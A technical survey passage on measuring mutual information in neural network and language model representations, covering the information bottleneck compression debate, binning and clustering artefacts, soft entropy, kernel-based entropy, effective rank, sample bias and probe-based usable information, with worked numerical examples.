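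Recovering the text from the last position's vector alone is much harder. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem guarantees that this vector identifies the text, but they leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze a small transformer trained on next-token prediction and trained a second network to reconstruct 512 tokens of text from the last position's final vector. The second network got 5.0 per cent of the tokens right, compared with 4.7 per cent when the frozen transformer was untrained and 33.5 per cent when it had been trained to reproduce its input.

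The second network does miss some information. A decoder trained together with the input-reproducing transformer reached 43.3 per cent, 10 points more than the one trained afterwards. That loss is too small to explain the 5 per cent. Badger accepts that on any finite set of texts all these models are almost certainly invertible, so their exact input information is the same. They differ in how much of it a decoder can learn to extract with limited computation.

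### Why the estimates move anyway

Suppose four equally likely inputs have the one-number representations 0.12, 0.22, 0.81 and 0.93. With bins of width 0.1 starting at zero, each number has its own bin, so the estimate of I(X;Z) is 2 bits. With bins of width 0.5, the first two numbers share one bin and the last two share another, so the estimate is 1 bit. Now suppose training moves the representations to 0.14, 0.16, 0.84 and 0.86. All four are still distinct, so the exact information is still 2 bits, but the estimate with width 0.1 falls to 1 bit.

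| Measurement | Before training (bits) | After training (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact information | 2 | 2 |
| Bins of width 0.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Bins of width 0.1, edges at 0, 0.1, 0.2 … | 2 | 1 |
| Bins of width 0.1, edges at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 … | 2 | 2 |
| Bins of width 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bin of width 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the five binned measurements shows compression, and it disappears if the bin edges move by 0.05. When compression appears, it means the representations have clustered at the chosen resolution.

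Scale has a similar effect. If a layer halves the original four numbers, they become 0.06, 0.11, 0.405 and 0.465. The last two now share a bin of width 0.1, so the estimate falls from 2 bits to 1.5, even though the next layer could recover the original numbers by doubling them. Geiger (2020) points out in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that shrinking the representations is generally equivalent to widening the bins.

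Adding noise instead of binning replaces the sharp bin edges with gradual transitions. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, an observer can distinguish the original four numbers almost perfectly, so the measured information is 2 bits. After training, the numbers in each pair are only two standard deviations apart, and the information falls to about 1.5 bits. If the noise is ten times smaller, the information is still 2 bits after training.

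Wide layers often have the opposite problem. Nearly every input has its own bin pattern, even when the bins are coarse, because the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons. When Goldfeld and colleagues divided each neuron's range into two bins in an image classifier trained on MNIST, the estimate for 10,000 images stayed close to its maximum of log 10,000 at all layers and epochs. Yet the distances between images of the same digit had shrunk relative to those between different digits, and most individual neurons in the third layer showed compression.

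### Tanh, ReLU and the compression phase

These effects explain much of the dispute that followed the 2017 experiment. Its inputs were discrete and its neurons used tanh, so the exact input information was 12 bits throughout training. When Goldfeld and colleagues reran the experiment with smaller and smaller bins, the curves flattened towards 12 bits.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, an updated version of a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues had already found that the compression phase depended on the activation function. They reproduced the phase with the original code, but when they replaced tanh with ReLU, the estimated input information in the ReLU layers only rose. They found the same difference in larger networks trained on MNIST, where they estimated information with added noise instead of bins.

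We can see why with a single neuron. Let its output be tanh(wX), where X is Gaussian, and divide the range from −1 to 1 into 30 bins. When the weight w is small, all outputs are near zero and occupy few bins. As w grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the estimated information rises. When w is very large, nearly all outputs are close to −1 or 1, so they occupy two bins and the estimate falls to about 1 bit. With ReLU, half of the outputs are exactly zero, but the other half spread out without limit as w grows, so the estimate keeps rising. Only the tanh estimate falls, even though tanh gives every input a different output and ReLU gives all negative inputs the same one.

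Saxe and colleagues also tested whether the randomness of training on small batches causes compression, as had been proposed. They trained networks on the full data set at every step, which removes this randomness, and the tanh networks compressed about as much as with small batches.

Goldfeld and colleagues made I(X;Z) meaningful by adding Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron, both during and after training. This noise destroys information, so I(X;Z) depends on the weights. A little noise hardly affected performance. Their MNIST network made about 50 errors on the validation images both without noise and with noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, but about 2,200 when the standard deviation was 0.5.

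In a noisy version of the 2017 network, input information rose as the representations spread out and fell as inputs of the same class gathered into clusters. The binned estimate rose and fell in much the same way, which suggests that the earlier studies had also been observing clusters. Saturated tanh neurons were one cause of clustering, but a network with purely linear neurons also compressed, as did a small example using a variant of ReLU. With larger noise, the clusters still formed but the information hardly fell, because the noise had blurred inputs of the same class together from the start. The bins of width 0.5 in the table had the same effect.

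Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that Saxe and colleagues' bins were too crude for ReLU. Those bins divided a single range, set by the largest activation in any layer at any point in training. Maximum activations can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs, so some layers' activations fell almost entirely into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bin edges for each layer and epoch, so that each bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. They also tried an estimator that adds noise scaled to each layer's largest activation.

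With these estimators, some ReLU networks compressed, some only gained input information and some did neither, depending on their random initial weights. Averaged over 50 initialisations, the ReLU curves were almost flat, while several other activation functions that do not saturate at both ends showed compression. So Saxe and colleagues were right that the activation function matters, but ReLU networks can still compress. The adaptive bins do not measure exact information either. With four bins, the estimate for the one-number example is 2 bits both before and after training, because the bins shift with the numbers.

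### Does compression help networks generalise?

Saxe and colleagues found counterexamples to the claim that compression explains generalisation. Tanh networks trained on 30 per cent of the data compressed strongly while overfitting. The linear networks they studied did not compress, yet generalised well or badly depending on the number of training examples. They calculated the information in these linear networks exactly, assuming a fixed amount of noise, so a poor estimator cannot explain the lack of compression.

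Goldfeld and colleagues suppressed compression in a noisy tanh network with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which limited saturation. The penalised network had a test accuracy of 98 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the network that compressed. Late in training, test loss began to rise in the compressing network but not in the penalised one. The penalty itself may have improved generalisation, but the experiment shows that a network can generalise well without compression.

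Chelombiev and colleagues found a significant correlation between accuracy and compression in the output layer but not in the hidden layers. A penalty on large weights increased compression and prevented overfitting, which is consistent with the original theory, but the penalty could also have caused both effects separately. Alomrani adds that architectures designed to be invertible cannot lose input information, yet they performed as well as the best networks of the time on standard benchmarks.

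Geiger reviewed 20 studies of the information plane and found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one. He also concluded that a good representation apparently need not be minimal. Almost all of this evidence comes from small classifiers. It refutes the claim that compression is necessary, but does not settle whether clustering helps in particular cases.

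One of Saxe and colleagues' experiments partly supports the original intuition. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the label and 70 that were pure noise. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while information about the whole input kept increasing. The fall happened during fitting rather than in a separate phase. A single curve for all of X can therefore hide the loss of irrelevant detail, which is a reason to measure parts of the input separately.

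### What can be said for the original measurements

Computers have finite precision, so the infinitely fine distinctions in the proofs do not exist in a real network. Chelombiev and colleagues even saw saturated activations that were identical as 64-bit numbers. But this defence cannot explain most of the compression in the 2017 curves, because the 30 bins are far coarser than the computer's arithmetic and the curves flatten when the bins shrink.

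A second defence is that binning approximates noise. A useful representation should not depend on differences that a slight disturbance would erase, and the noisy networks studied by Goldfeld and colleagues behaved much like ordinary ones. Saxe and colleagues object that an ordinary network contains neither bins nor noise, so the size chosen for either is arbitrary. They describe linear networks that compute the same function, and so generalise identically, but have different amounts of information once an analyst adds noise to their hidden layers.

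The most persuasive defence is that the estimates are geometric, but geometry is what matters. A classifier that groups all cat pictures in a tight cluster has done something useful, even if each picture keeps its own point within the cluster. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, who ran the 2017 experiment with Tishby, writes in his doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), that the work on noisy networks clarifies the geometric effects of compression. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) cites evidence that networks trained without labels also cluster their inputs by meaning. Geiger, who rejects the causal claim about generalisation, also thinks the information plane is worth keeping as a picture of geometry.

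Anyone who uses this defence has to give up the claim that the layers discard the input. They also have to justify the chosen resolution, since different geometric measures can give conflicting results for the same vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues extended each of 100 prompts with 1,000 different tokens and examined the resulting vectors in GPT-2 Small. From the first layer to the last, the vectors became more compressed in the sense that the number of dimensions needed to describe them locally fell from 20.8 to 16.4. Yet they also became easier to tell apart, as the average smallest distance between them rose from 1.9 to 4.6.

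### Three quantities that can change

Researchers can replace the exact I(X;Z) with information at a stated resolution, information through stated noise, or usable information. All three can change during training, and each depends on a choice the researcher has to report.

Information at a stated resolution is I(X; B(Z)), where B assigns each vector to a bin or cluster. It measures how well these groups distinguish the inputs. Researchers should report the number and placement of the groups and any rescaling of the vectors. Without rescaling, the estimate can rise from one layer to the next, although exact information cannot, by the data processing inequality. For example, suppose a layer maps four equally likely inputs to 0.14, 0.16, 0.84 and 0.86. If the next layer multiplies these values by ten, the estimate with bins of width 0.1 rises from 1 bit to 2. Most current transformers normalise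 each vector before attention and the feed-forward network use it, so a resolution relative to the vectors' length is often more sensible than a fixed one. Repeating the measurement at several resolutions shows whether a fall in the estimate depends on one setting.

Information through stated noise is I(X; Z + ε), where ε is random noise of known size. This is a true mutual information, and it is finite for any fixed amount of Gaussian noise if the vectors have limited spread. It measures the information later layers receive when the noise is part of the network, as in Goldfeld and colleagues' experiments, but if the researcher adds noise only for the analysis, it measures how well the representation would withstand a disturbance that never occurs. Estimating it requires many samples in both cases. Goldfeld and colleagues used about 4 million for the small 2017 network, and the number required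 grows exponentially with layer width.

Usable information is what a stated family of predictors, such as linear probes, can extract from Z. It depends on the family and, in practice, on the data and computation available to train the predictor. Unlike exact information, it can increase when a layer only rearranges the information already present. Badger's reconstruction test measures usable information. His decoder recovered nearly seven times as many tokens from the transformer trained to reproduce its input as from the one trained to predict the next token, even though both transformers' representations determine the input text exactly.

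## Estimators that group or compare representations

Researchers can measure information at a stated resolution without training a predictor. They can sort the vectors into groups and count how often each group occurs with each token, or compare the vectors in pairs and measure how varied the collection is. The formulas below are for I(X;Z), and replacing the input X with the label Y gives I(Z;Y).

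### Binning each dimension

The method of the 2017 experiment, which treats a layer's pattern of bins as one symbol T, works in principle for any layer. If p(t) is the share of vectors with pattern t, then

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log p(t) and I(X;T) = H(T) − Σ p(x) H(T|X=x).

The last term repeats the count within the group of vectors for each token x.

Conklin and colleagues rule this method out for large models because it uses too much memory. In the implementation they describe, each number expands into one entry per bin, so 50 bins take 50 times the memory. For OLMo 2 32B, a single text of 512 tokens would need about 8.4 billion entries.

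A program that stores only the bin numbers avoids most of this cost, but in wide layers nearly every vector still has its own pattern. If every pattern is unique, H(T) is log N for N vectors, and a group of n_x vectors has an entropy of log n_x. The estimate is then

I(X;T) = log N − Σ (n_x/N) log n_x = −Σ (n_x/N) log(n_x/N).

This is the entropy of the tokens in the sample, so it is the same for every layer, checkpoint and model. Wider bins do not reliably help, because a few very large activations can leave most of the others in a single bin. Voita and colleagues already considered the method infeasible at 512 neurons per layer.

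### Clustering whole vectors

Clustering sorts whole vectors instead of single numbers. The usual algorithm, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. Voita and colleagues used a version that updates the centres from small random batches. If p(c,x) is the share of vectors with cluster c and token x, the estimate is

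I(X;C) = Σ p(c,x) log [p(c,x) / (p(c) p(x))].

The number of clusters, k, determines how finely the estimator can distinguish representations. The estimate cannot exceed either log₂ k or the entropy of the tokens. Voita and colleagues used 10,000 clusters and 1,000 tokens, so the first limit is 13.3 bits and the second is at most 10 bits.

Each pass compares the vectors with all the centres, which takes a lot of computation. For OLMo 2 32B, Conklin and colleagues would have needed 9,600 separate clusterings in 5,120 dimensions, one for each of 64 layers at each of 150 checkpoints. They would also have had to store all the vectors, or run the text through the model a second time to assign the vectors to the finished clusters.

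K-means fits its centres to the data, so if training halves every distance between vectors, the clusters and the estimate stay the same. This removes the scale artefact that affects fixed bins, but the estimate then responds only to relative distances. The result can also depend on the random starting centres, so the clustering is worth repeating with several sets of them.

Because information is difficult to estimate from finite samples in many dimensions, Voita and colleagues also used a form of canonical correlation analysis, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely one set of vectors matches a linear transformation of another. By this measure, the translation encoder changed less with each layer, while the changes in the two models trained to predict tokens did not steadily decrease. This fits the clustering result, in which the translation encoder lost little information about its tokens.

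A neural network can also learn the groups. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) uses a vector-quantised variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns a block of hidden states from several layers and positions into one vector, and the algorithm replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the block from that entry. The entry's number identifies the cluster, so Z can be all the states of a prompt at once.

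In one path-finding task, this compression reduced an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes, and the reconstruction error was 75 per cent of the size of the original. Training can also leave much of the codebook unused, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues reset unused codes and added penalties to the loss. These choices affect which distinctions the codes preserve, so the researchers compare estimates only within one fixed set of codes.

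### Soft entropy

Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), introduced an estimator that does not require binning each neuron or fitting clusters. Conklin and colleagues applied it to language models as follows.

1. Divide each vector by its length, so that all vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1.
2. Draw m reference points w₁, …, w_m at random from the same sphere.
3. Compute the cosine between each vector and each reference point.
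4. Divide the cosines by a temperature ε and apply a softmax, which gives each vector a set of shares that add up to 1:

   q_i(z) = exp(cos(z, w_i)/ε) / Σ_j exp(cos(z, w_j)/ε).

5. Average the shares over all vectors in the layer and compute the entropy of the average, H(Z) = −Σ q̄_i log q̄_i.
6. Compute H(Z|X) in the same way from each token's group of vectors, and subtract it from H(Z).

For example, take the vector (3, 4), which has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), and three reference points.

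| Reference point | Cosine | Share at ε = 0.5 | Share at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.387 | 0.119 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.578 | 0.881 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.6 | 0.035 | 0.000 |

The entropy of these shares is 1.16 bits at ε = 0.5 and 0.53 bits at ε = 0.1. A second vector, (−3, 4), belongs to a different token and has the same shares with the first and last swapped. At ε = 0.5, the average of the two sets of shares has an entropy of 1.40 bits, so the estimate of I(X;Z) is 1.40 − 1.16, or 0.25 bits when calculated from the unrounded entropies. The exact information is 1 bit, because the two vectors differ.

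A lower temperature ε makes the assignment sharper, but it does not always raise the estimate. At ε = 0.1 the estimate is only 0.12 bits, and it approaches zero as ε shrinks further, because (0, 1) is the nearest reference point to both vectors. It also approaches zero as ε grows, because every vector is then assigned equally to all reference points.

The soft-entropy estimate equals the mutual information between X and a reference point picked at random for each vector, using the vector's shares as probabilities. This random choice adds noise, so with enough data the estimate cannot exceed the exact I(X;Z).

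The first step discards the length of every vector, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) have identical shares. This prevents a few very long vectors, such as those at the start of a text, from dominating the result. Conklin and colleagues defend the choice by noting that cosines are standard in language processing and that some work finds length mostly encodes token frequency. But a token's frequency is a clue to its identity, so the estimate may miss some information about the input.

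The estimate also falls when all the vectors share a large common component, even if they stay as far apart as before. Adding (0, 10) to both vectors in the example turns them into (3, 14) and (−3, 14), which point in nearly the same direction. At ε = 0.5 the estimate drops from 0.25 to 0.03 bits, although the next layer could undo the change by subtracting (0, 10). The entropy is therefore best understood as a measure of how widely the vectors' directions spread. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) interprets it this way for networks that solve optimisation problems.

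The method's main advantage is that it needs little computation or storage. It computes only m cosines and a softmax for each vector, and it can process vectors as the model produces them, without storing them. Measuring 10,000 texts took Conklin and colleagues about 10 minutes on two H100 processors, 40 on four or 70 on eight, depending on the size of the model, and most of the computation was for running the model. They used 100 reference points and chose ε according to the width of the vectors.

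With 50 points instead of 100, OLMo 2 7B followed the same overall path through the information plane, with slightly higher values. Part of that difference may come from dividing every entropy by log m, where m is the number of points, to keep it between 0 and 1. The same number of bits is a larger fraction of log 50 than of log 100.

### Matrix-based entropy

Pairwise comparison avoids groups altogether. Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012), in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*, started from Rényi's family of entropies,

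H_α(X) = (1/(1−α)) log Σ p(x)^α,

which becomes Shannon's entropy as α approaches 1. When α = 2 and a sum of Gaussian bumps approximates the distribution, the estimate depends only on the average similarity between pairs of data points. The researcher never needs the probabilities themselves. Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues extended this idea from the average similarity to the whole table of similarities.

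To apply their method to N vectors, first build an N × N table, the Gram matrix, whose entries come from a similarity function called a kernel. With a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the entry for vectors i and j is

K_ij = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ²).

Then divide the matrix by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, so that its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N add up to 1. For α = 1, the entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ λ_i log λ_i.

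Suppose four vectors form two tight clusters of two, far apart. Similarity is about 1 within a cluster and about 0 between clusters:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing the matrix by its trace, 4, gives eigenvalues of ½, ½, 0 and 0, so the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for two equally likely groups. Four vectors all far from one another would have an entropy of 2 bits, and four identical vectors would have an entropy of 0.

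Mutual information also requires a joint entropy. Build a second Gram matrix for the labels and multiply the two matrices entry by entry, an operation known as the Hadamard product. A pair scores highly in the product only if it is similar in both matrices. After normalising the product, compute its entropy H(Z,Y), and then

I(Z;Y) = H(Z) + H(Y) − H(Z,Y).

If vectors 1 and 2 have one label and vectors 3 and 4 another, the product equals the matrix above, and I(Z;Y) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If instead 1 and 3 share a label and 2 and 4 share the other, only the diagonal entries of the product are nonzero. The joint entropy is then 2 bits, and I(Z;Y) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits.

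The kernel width sets the resolution. If it is very small, every vector is similar only to itself, so H(Z) is log N and the estimate equals H(Y) whatever the vectors encode. Binning saturates in the same way in wide layers. If the width is very large, all vectors are similar to each other and the estimate is near zero.

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, applied this method to language models. They scaled all vectors to length 1, used a Gaussian kernel of width 1, and represented the label by the embedding of the correct next token. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, so their similarity is

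exp(−(2 − 2 cos θ)/2) = exp(cos θ − 1).

The similarity is exp(−2), or 0.135, for opposite vectors and 0.37 for vectors at right angles. No pair can have a similarity near zero, which lowers the estimates. One hundred vectors at right angles to one another have an entropy of 5.10 bits instead of log₂ 100, or 6.64. If each vector also has its own label, and the label embeddings are at right angles too, the estimated information is 3.94 bits instead of 6.64. The effect is much stronger when vectors point in similar directions. One hundred distinct vectors with a cosine of 0.9 between every pair have an entropy of only 1.07 bits.

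Chang and colleagues' estimates are correspondingly small. For GPT-2 Small, trained to continue arithmetic sequences hidden among random numbers, the estimate peaked at 0.27 in the tenth of 12 layers. Predictions made directly from that layer were right 53 per cent of the time on sequences like those in training, where the label had 13 about equally likely values. That accuracy requires at least 1 bit of information about the label, well above 0.27 even if the estimate is in nats. Laplacian and polynomial kernels changed the size of the estimates but not the overall pattern, so the sizes are comparable only for the same kernel and settings.

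They also extended the kernel to labels of several tokens by averaging the similarities between all the tokens of one text and all the tokens of another, so a whole summary can serve as Y. But the average doesn't account for word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" count as the same label if each word's embedding is independent of its position.

For N vectors, the matrix has N² entries, and finding its eigenvalues takes on the order of N³ operations. Ten thousand vectors are manageable, but the 5 million positions in Conklin and colleagues' sample would require 25 trillion entries. Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues converge at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the data. This guarantees that a sample gives a good estimate of the matrix-based quantity, but that quantity depends on the kernel and need not be close to Shannon's mutual information.

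### Effective rank

With the linear kernel, the similarity of two vectors is their dot product, so the Gram matrix is ZZᵀ. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the D × D matrix ZᵀZ, where D is the length of each vector. Researchers can therefore use whichever matrix is smaller, which makes large samples practical. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the linear kernel in *Layer by Layer* to measure how the token vectors of a prompt spread over different directions.

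Entropy computed with a linear kernel depends on the directions the vectors span, whereas entropy computed with a Gaussian kernel depends on how they cluster. If the two clusters in the last example are on opposite sides of the origin, with all four vectors on one line through it, the linear-kernel entropy is 0. If the clusters are at right angles and equally far from the origin, the linear-kernel entropy is 1 bit. With a narrow Gaussian kernel, the entropy is about 1 bit in both cases.

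Effective rank is the exponential of this entropy, or 2 to the power of the entropy in bits. Two equal eigenvalues have an entropy of 1 bit and an effective rank of 2. If the normalised eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits and the effective rank is 1.38, because the second direction contributes little.

Some papers normalise the singular values of Z, which are the square roots of these eigenvalues. Singular values of 3 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.75, while the corresponding eigenvalues, 9 and 1, give 1.38. Squaring makes the largest direction more dominant, so the singular-value version is never smaller than the eigenvalue version. The example contradicts a theorem in Skean and colleagues' paper, which states the opposite inequality. Comparing published effective ranks requires knowing which version each one uses.

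Effective rank measures roughly how many directions a layer's vectors spread across, not how many inputs the layer can distinguish. A layer that places a million texts at different points in a plane has an effective rank of at most 2, yet it may distinguish all of them. Effective rank also depends on the lengths of the vectors unless the researcher normalises them, so a single very long vector can make a whole layer appear compressed.

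### Ceilings

Every estimate here has a maximum that depends on the method's settings and not on the model. Soft entropy cannot exceed log m, or 6.64 bits when m = 100, because the shares cover only m reference points. A Gram matrix of N samples has N eigenvalues, so its entropy cannot exceed log N. Chang and colleagues estimated information from random subsamples of 100 examples, so their limit was also 6.64 bits. With a linear kernel, the limit is the logarithm of N or D, whichever is smaller.

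A long context contains far more information than this. If each of 512 tokens adds 1 bit of uncertainty, the entropy of the text is 512 bits. Two layers could therefore have almost the same estimate even if one layer's vectors contain 50 bits about the context and the other's contain 500.

Estimates can also fall well short of their ceilings. Across the open models that Conklin and colleagues measured, the highest estimate for the current token was 0.15 on their scale from 0 to 1, or about 1 bit (0.15 × 6.64). The exact information equals the token's full entropy, which is several bits. Under the same settings, these values can show that one checkpoint separates tokens more clearly than another, but they don't measure how many bits the model retains.

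### Small samples

Counting tends to overestimate mutual information when data are scarce. Suppose we toss two unrelated coins together twice. In one case out of four, both coins change sides between the tosses, so each coin appears to determine the other and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise the estimate is 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0.

For large samples, the average excess in bits is approximately

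(K_X − 1)(K_Z − 1) / (2N ln 2),

where K_X and K_Z are the numbers of possible values. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign, but the bias is upward. Small samples lower the estimates of H(X), H(Z) and H(X,Z), and they lower the joint entropy most because it has the most possible values. Since mutual information subtracts the joint entropy, the estimate is too high.

For the 1,000 tokens, 10,000 clusters and 5 million vectors in Voita and colleagues' experiment, the formula gives an excess of 1.4 bits. The actual excess was probably smaller, because many combinations of token and cluster are very unlikely. It may also vary between layers. More combinations occur where the clusters separate tokens poorly, so the excess is larger there and can partly hide a loss of information.

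Rare n-grams make the problem worse. With binning or clustering, a context that occurs only once has a conditional entropy of zero. With soft entropy, its conditional entropy is only that of its own shares, such as the 1.16 bits in the worked example. Rare contexts therefore raise I(X;Z), and rare continuations raise I(Z;Y) in the same way.

If every window before and after a position occurs only once, H(Z|X) and H(Z|Y) both equal the average entropy of a single vector's shares, so the two information estimates are identical. The model's point then lies exactly on the diagonal of the information plane, even if the model is untrained. If training makes the vectors less spread out, both estimates fall together.

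Sparse groups could therefore have contributed to the joint decline that Conklin and colleagues found with three- and four-token windows. They could also help explain why the estimates were closer to the diagonal for longer windows, especially at four tokens, where the data were so sparse that some estimates crossed it.

As a simple control, researchers can shuffle the vectors among the groups, keeping group sizes the same, and repeat the estimate. Any information that remains after shuffling comes from the limited sample. If the shuffled estimate for three-token windows is close to the original estimate, most of the original reflects group size. Researchers should repeat this control at every layer and checkpoint because the bias can change with the representations.

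An estimate can stop changing as the sample grows and still be wrong, so *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) assesses accuracy separately. The paper compares estimators of discrete entropy and finds that some need far fewer samples than others to settle. On a domain of 65,536 values, one estimator settled at about 1,000 samples for entropy but about 4,000 for mutual information.

### Testing an estimator on a known answer

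No one knows the true information in a language model's vectors at a given resolution, but researchers can construct a test in which they choose the answer. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues began with a variable A that takes 1,024 equally likely values, so its entropy is 10 bits. A second variable B equals A with probability p and otherwise takes one of the other 1,023 values at random. The mutual information is then

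I(A;B) = 10 − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂ 1,023,

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. It is 10 bits at p = 1, 8.5 bits at p = 0.9 and 4 bits at p = 0.5.

They then replaced the symbols with real hidden states. For each value of A, they ran a random ten-token text through a trained language model and took the outputs of 11 layers at all ten positions, a total of 84,480 numbers. For each value of B, they took a final-layer vector of 768 numbers. The estimator received only these states, which matched the size and format of the data in their actual experiments but contained at most 10 bits of relevant information.

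With their learned codes, the estimates rose with p for every codebook size and came closer to the true curve as the codebook grew. In a harder version, each symbol had 16 texts that differed by one token, and the codes were trained with added noise. In the hardest version, the 16 texts were unrelated. The estimates still rose with p in both versions.

Getting the order right is a weak requirement, however. Raising p only makes the dependent case more common, so any fixed grouping that keeps some connection between A and B will produce higher estimates, given enough data. The growing agreement with the true curve is better evidence. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues rescaled the estimates for each codebook size before comparing them, so the test can't show whether the values in bits were correct, and an estimator that always returned half the true information would pass.

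The same construction can test the other estimators if the researcher compares the results in bits. Soft entropy with 100 reference points would fail at p = 1 because it cannot exceed 6.64 bits. The test is more useful if it uses the same layer and number of vectors as the real measurement, and groups as small as the n-gram groups, because an estimator that works with thousands of examples of each symbol may fail with two.

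When the true value is unknown, a researcher can at least check that the estimate moves in the expected direction. Skean and colleagues altered the prompts they gave to a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Repeating tokens lowered the entropy in the middle layers, while substituting random tokens raised it, especially in the first few layers. Longer prompts also had higher entropy because they contained more vectors, so researchers should compare raw entropies only between prompts of the same length.

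| Method | What sets the resolution | Ceiling | Cost | What the result ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binning each dimension | Width and position of the bins | log N for N vectors | One pass, with up to b times the memory for b bins | How far apart two different patterns are |
| k-means clustering | Number of clusters, k | log k | Many comparisons with k centres, repeated for each layer and checkpoint | Differences within a cluster, and overall scale |
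| Learned codes | Codebook size and training loss | Logarithm of the codebook size | Training an encoder and decoder for each kind of block | Differences between blocks with the same code |
| Soft entropy | Number of reference points, m, and temperature | log m | One pass, with m cosines per vector | Vector length, and directions the reference points do not separate |
| Matrix-based entropy, Gaussian kernel | Kernel width relative to the distances between vectors | log N | N² similarities and about N³ operations | Differences much smaller than the kernel width |
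| Matrix-based entropy, linear kernel, and effective rank | Relative strength of the directions | Entropy: log of the smaller of N and D; effective rank: the smaller of N and D | Eigenvalues of an N × N or D × D matrix | How many separate groups lie along a direction |

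## Estimators that train a predictor

Researchers can train a probe to predict the label from a layer's vectors instead of grouping or comparing the vectors. If the probe predicts better than a model that never sees the vectors, the vectors must contain information about the label, and the size of the improvement gives an estimate of how much, in bits. Researchers can do the same for the input by training a decoder to reconstruct the text from the vectors.

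### From a loss to a number of bits

Let q(y|z) be the probability that a probe gives to label y when it sees vector z. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log q(y|z) over the data, the same formula as a language model's training loss. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this loss into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y|Z) + average of D[p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z)].

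The first part is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second is the probe's own error, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Since I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), it follows that

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

Suppose the next token has an entropy of 10 bits, and a probe on layer 12 predicts it with a loss of 6 bits. Layer 12 then contains at least 4 bits of information about the next token. If a better probe reaches 5.5 bits, the bound rises to 4.5 bits. A probe that is often confidently wrong can have a loss above 10 bits, which makes the bound negative. A negative bound is valid but uninformative, because mutual information is never below zero.

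The loss has to be measured on text that the probe did not see in training. A large probe can memorise its training examples and bring their loss close to zero, which would suggest that the layer contains all 10 bits. The label's entropy needs less care, because counting tokens in a sample tends to underestimate H(Y), which lowers the estimate and so keeps it a valid lower bound.

The model's own output matrix is already a trained predictor for the last layer. The label entropy H(Y) minus the model's loss on new text is therefore a lower bound on the last layer's information about the label, and we can compute it at every checkpoint without extra training.

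### Usable information

A weak probe gives a loose bound on Shannon's mutual information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the probe's limits part of the definition instead. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y|Z) be the lowest cross-entropy that any member of V can reach when it sees Z, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can reach without seeing Z. The usable information is

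I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

The family V must include predictors that ignore Z, so usable information is never negative. It is zero when Z and Y are independent, and it equals the mutual information I(Z;Y) when V contains every possible predictor. Ordinary classifiers can learn the label frequencies without using Z, so for them H_V(Y) equals H(Y) and the usable information is at most I(Z;Y).

Usable information can rise with depth even though Shannon information cannot. In an example with four equally likely phrases, layer 1 uses the first number of its vector to record whether a phrase contains "not" and the second to record whether it contains "bad". Layer 2 adds 1 to the third number when both words are present.

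| Phrase | Label | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | positive | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| bad | negative | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| not good | negative | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| not bad | positive | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

Both layers contain 1 bit of information about the label. A linear classifier on layer 1 can do no better than give each label a probability of one half, because no weighted sum of the first two numbers separates positive from negative. Its loss is 1 bit, so the linearly usable information is zero. On layer 2, the sum first + second − 2 × third is 0 for positive phrases and 1 for negative ones. A linear classifier can therefore bring its loss as close to zero as we like, so the linearly usable information is 1 bit.

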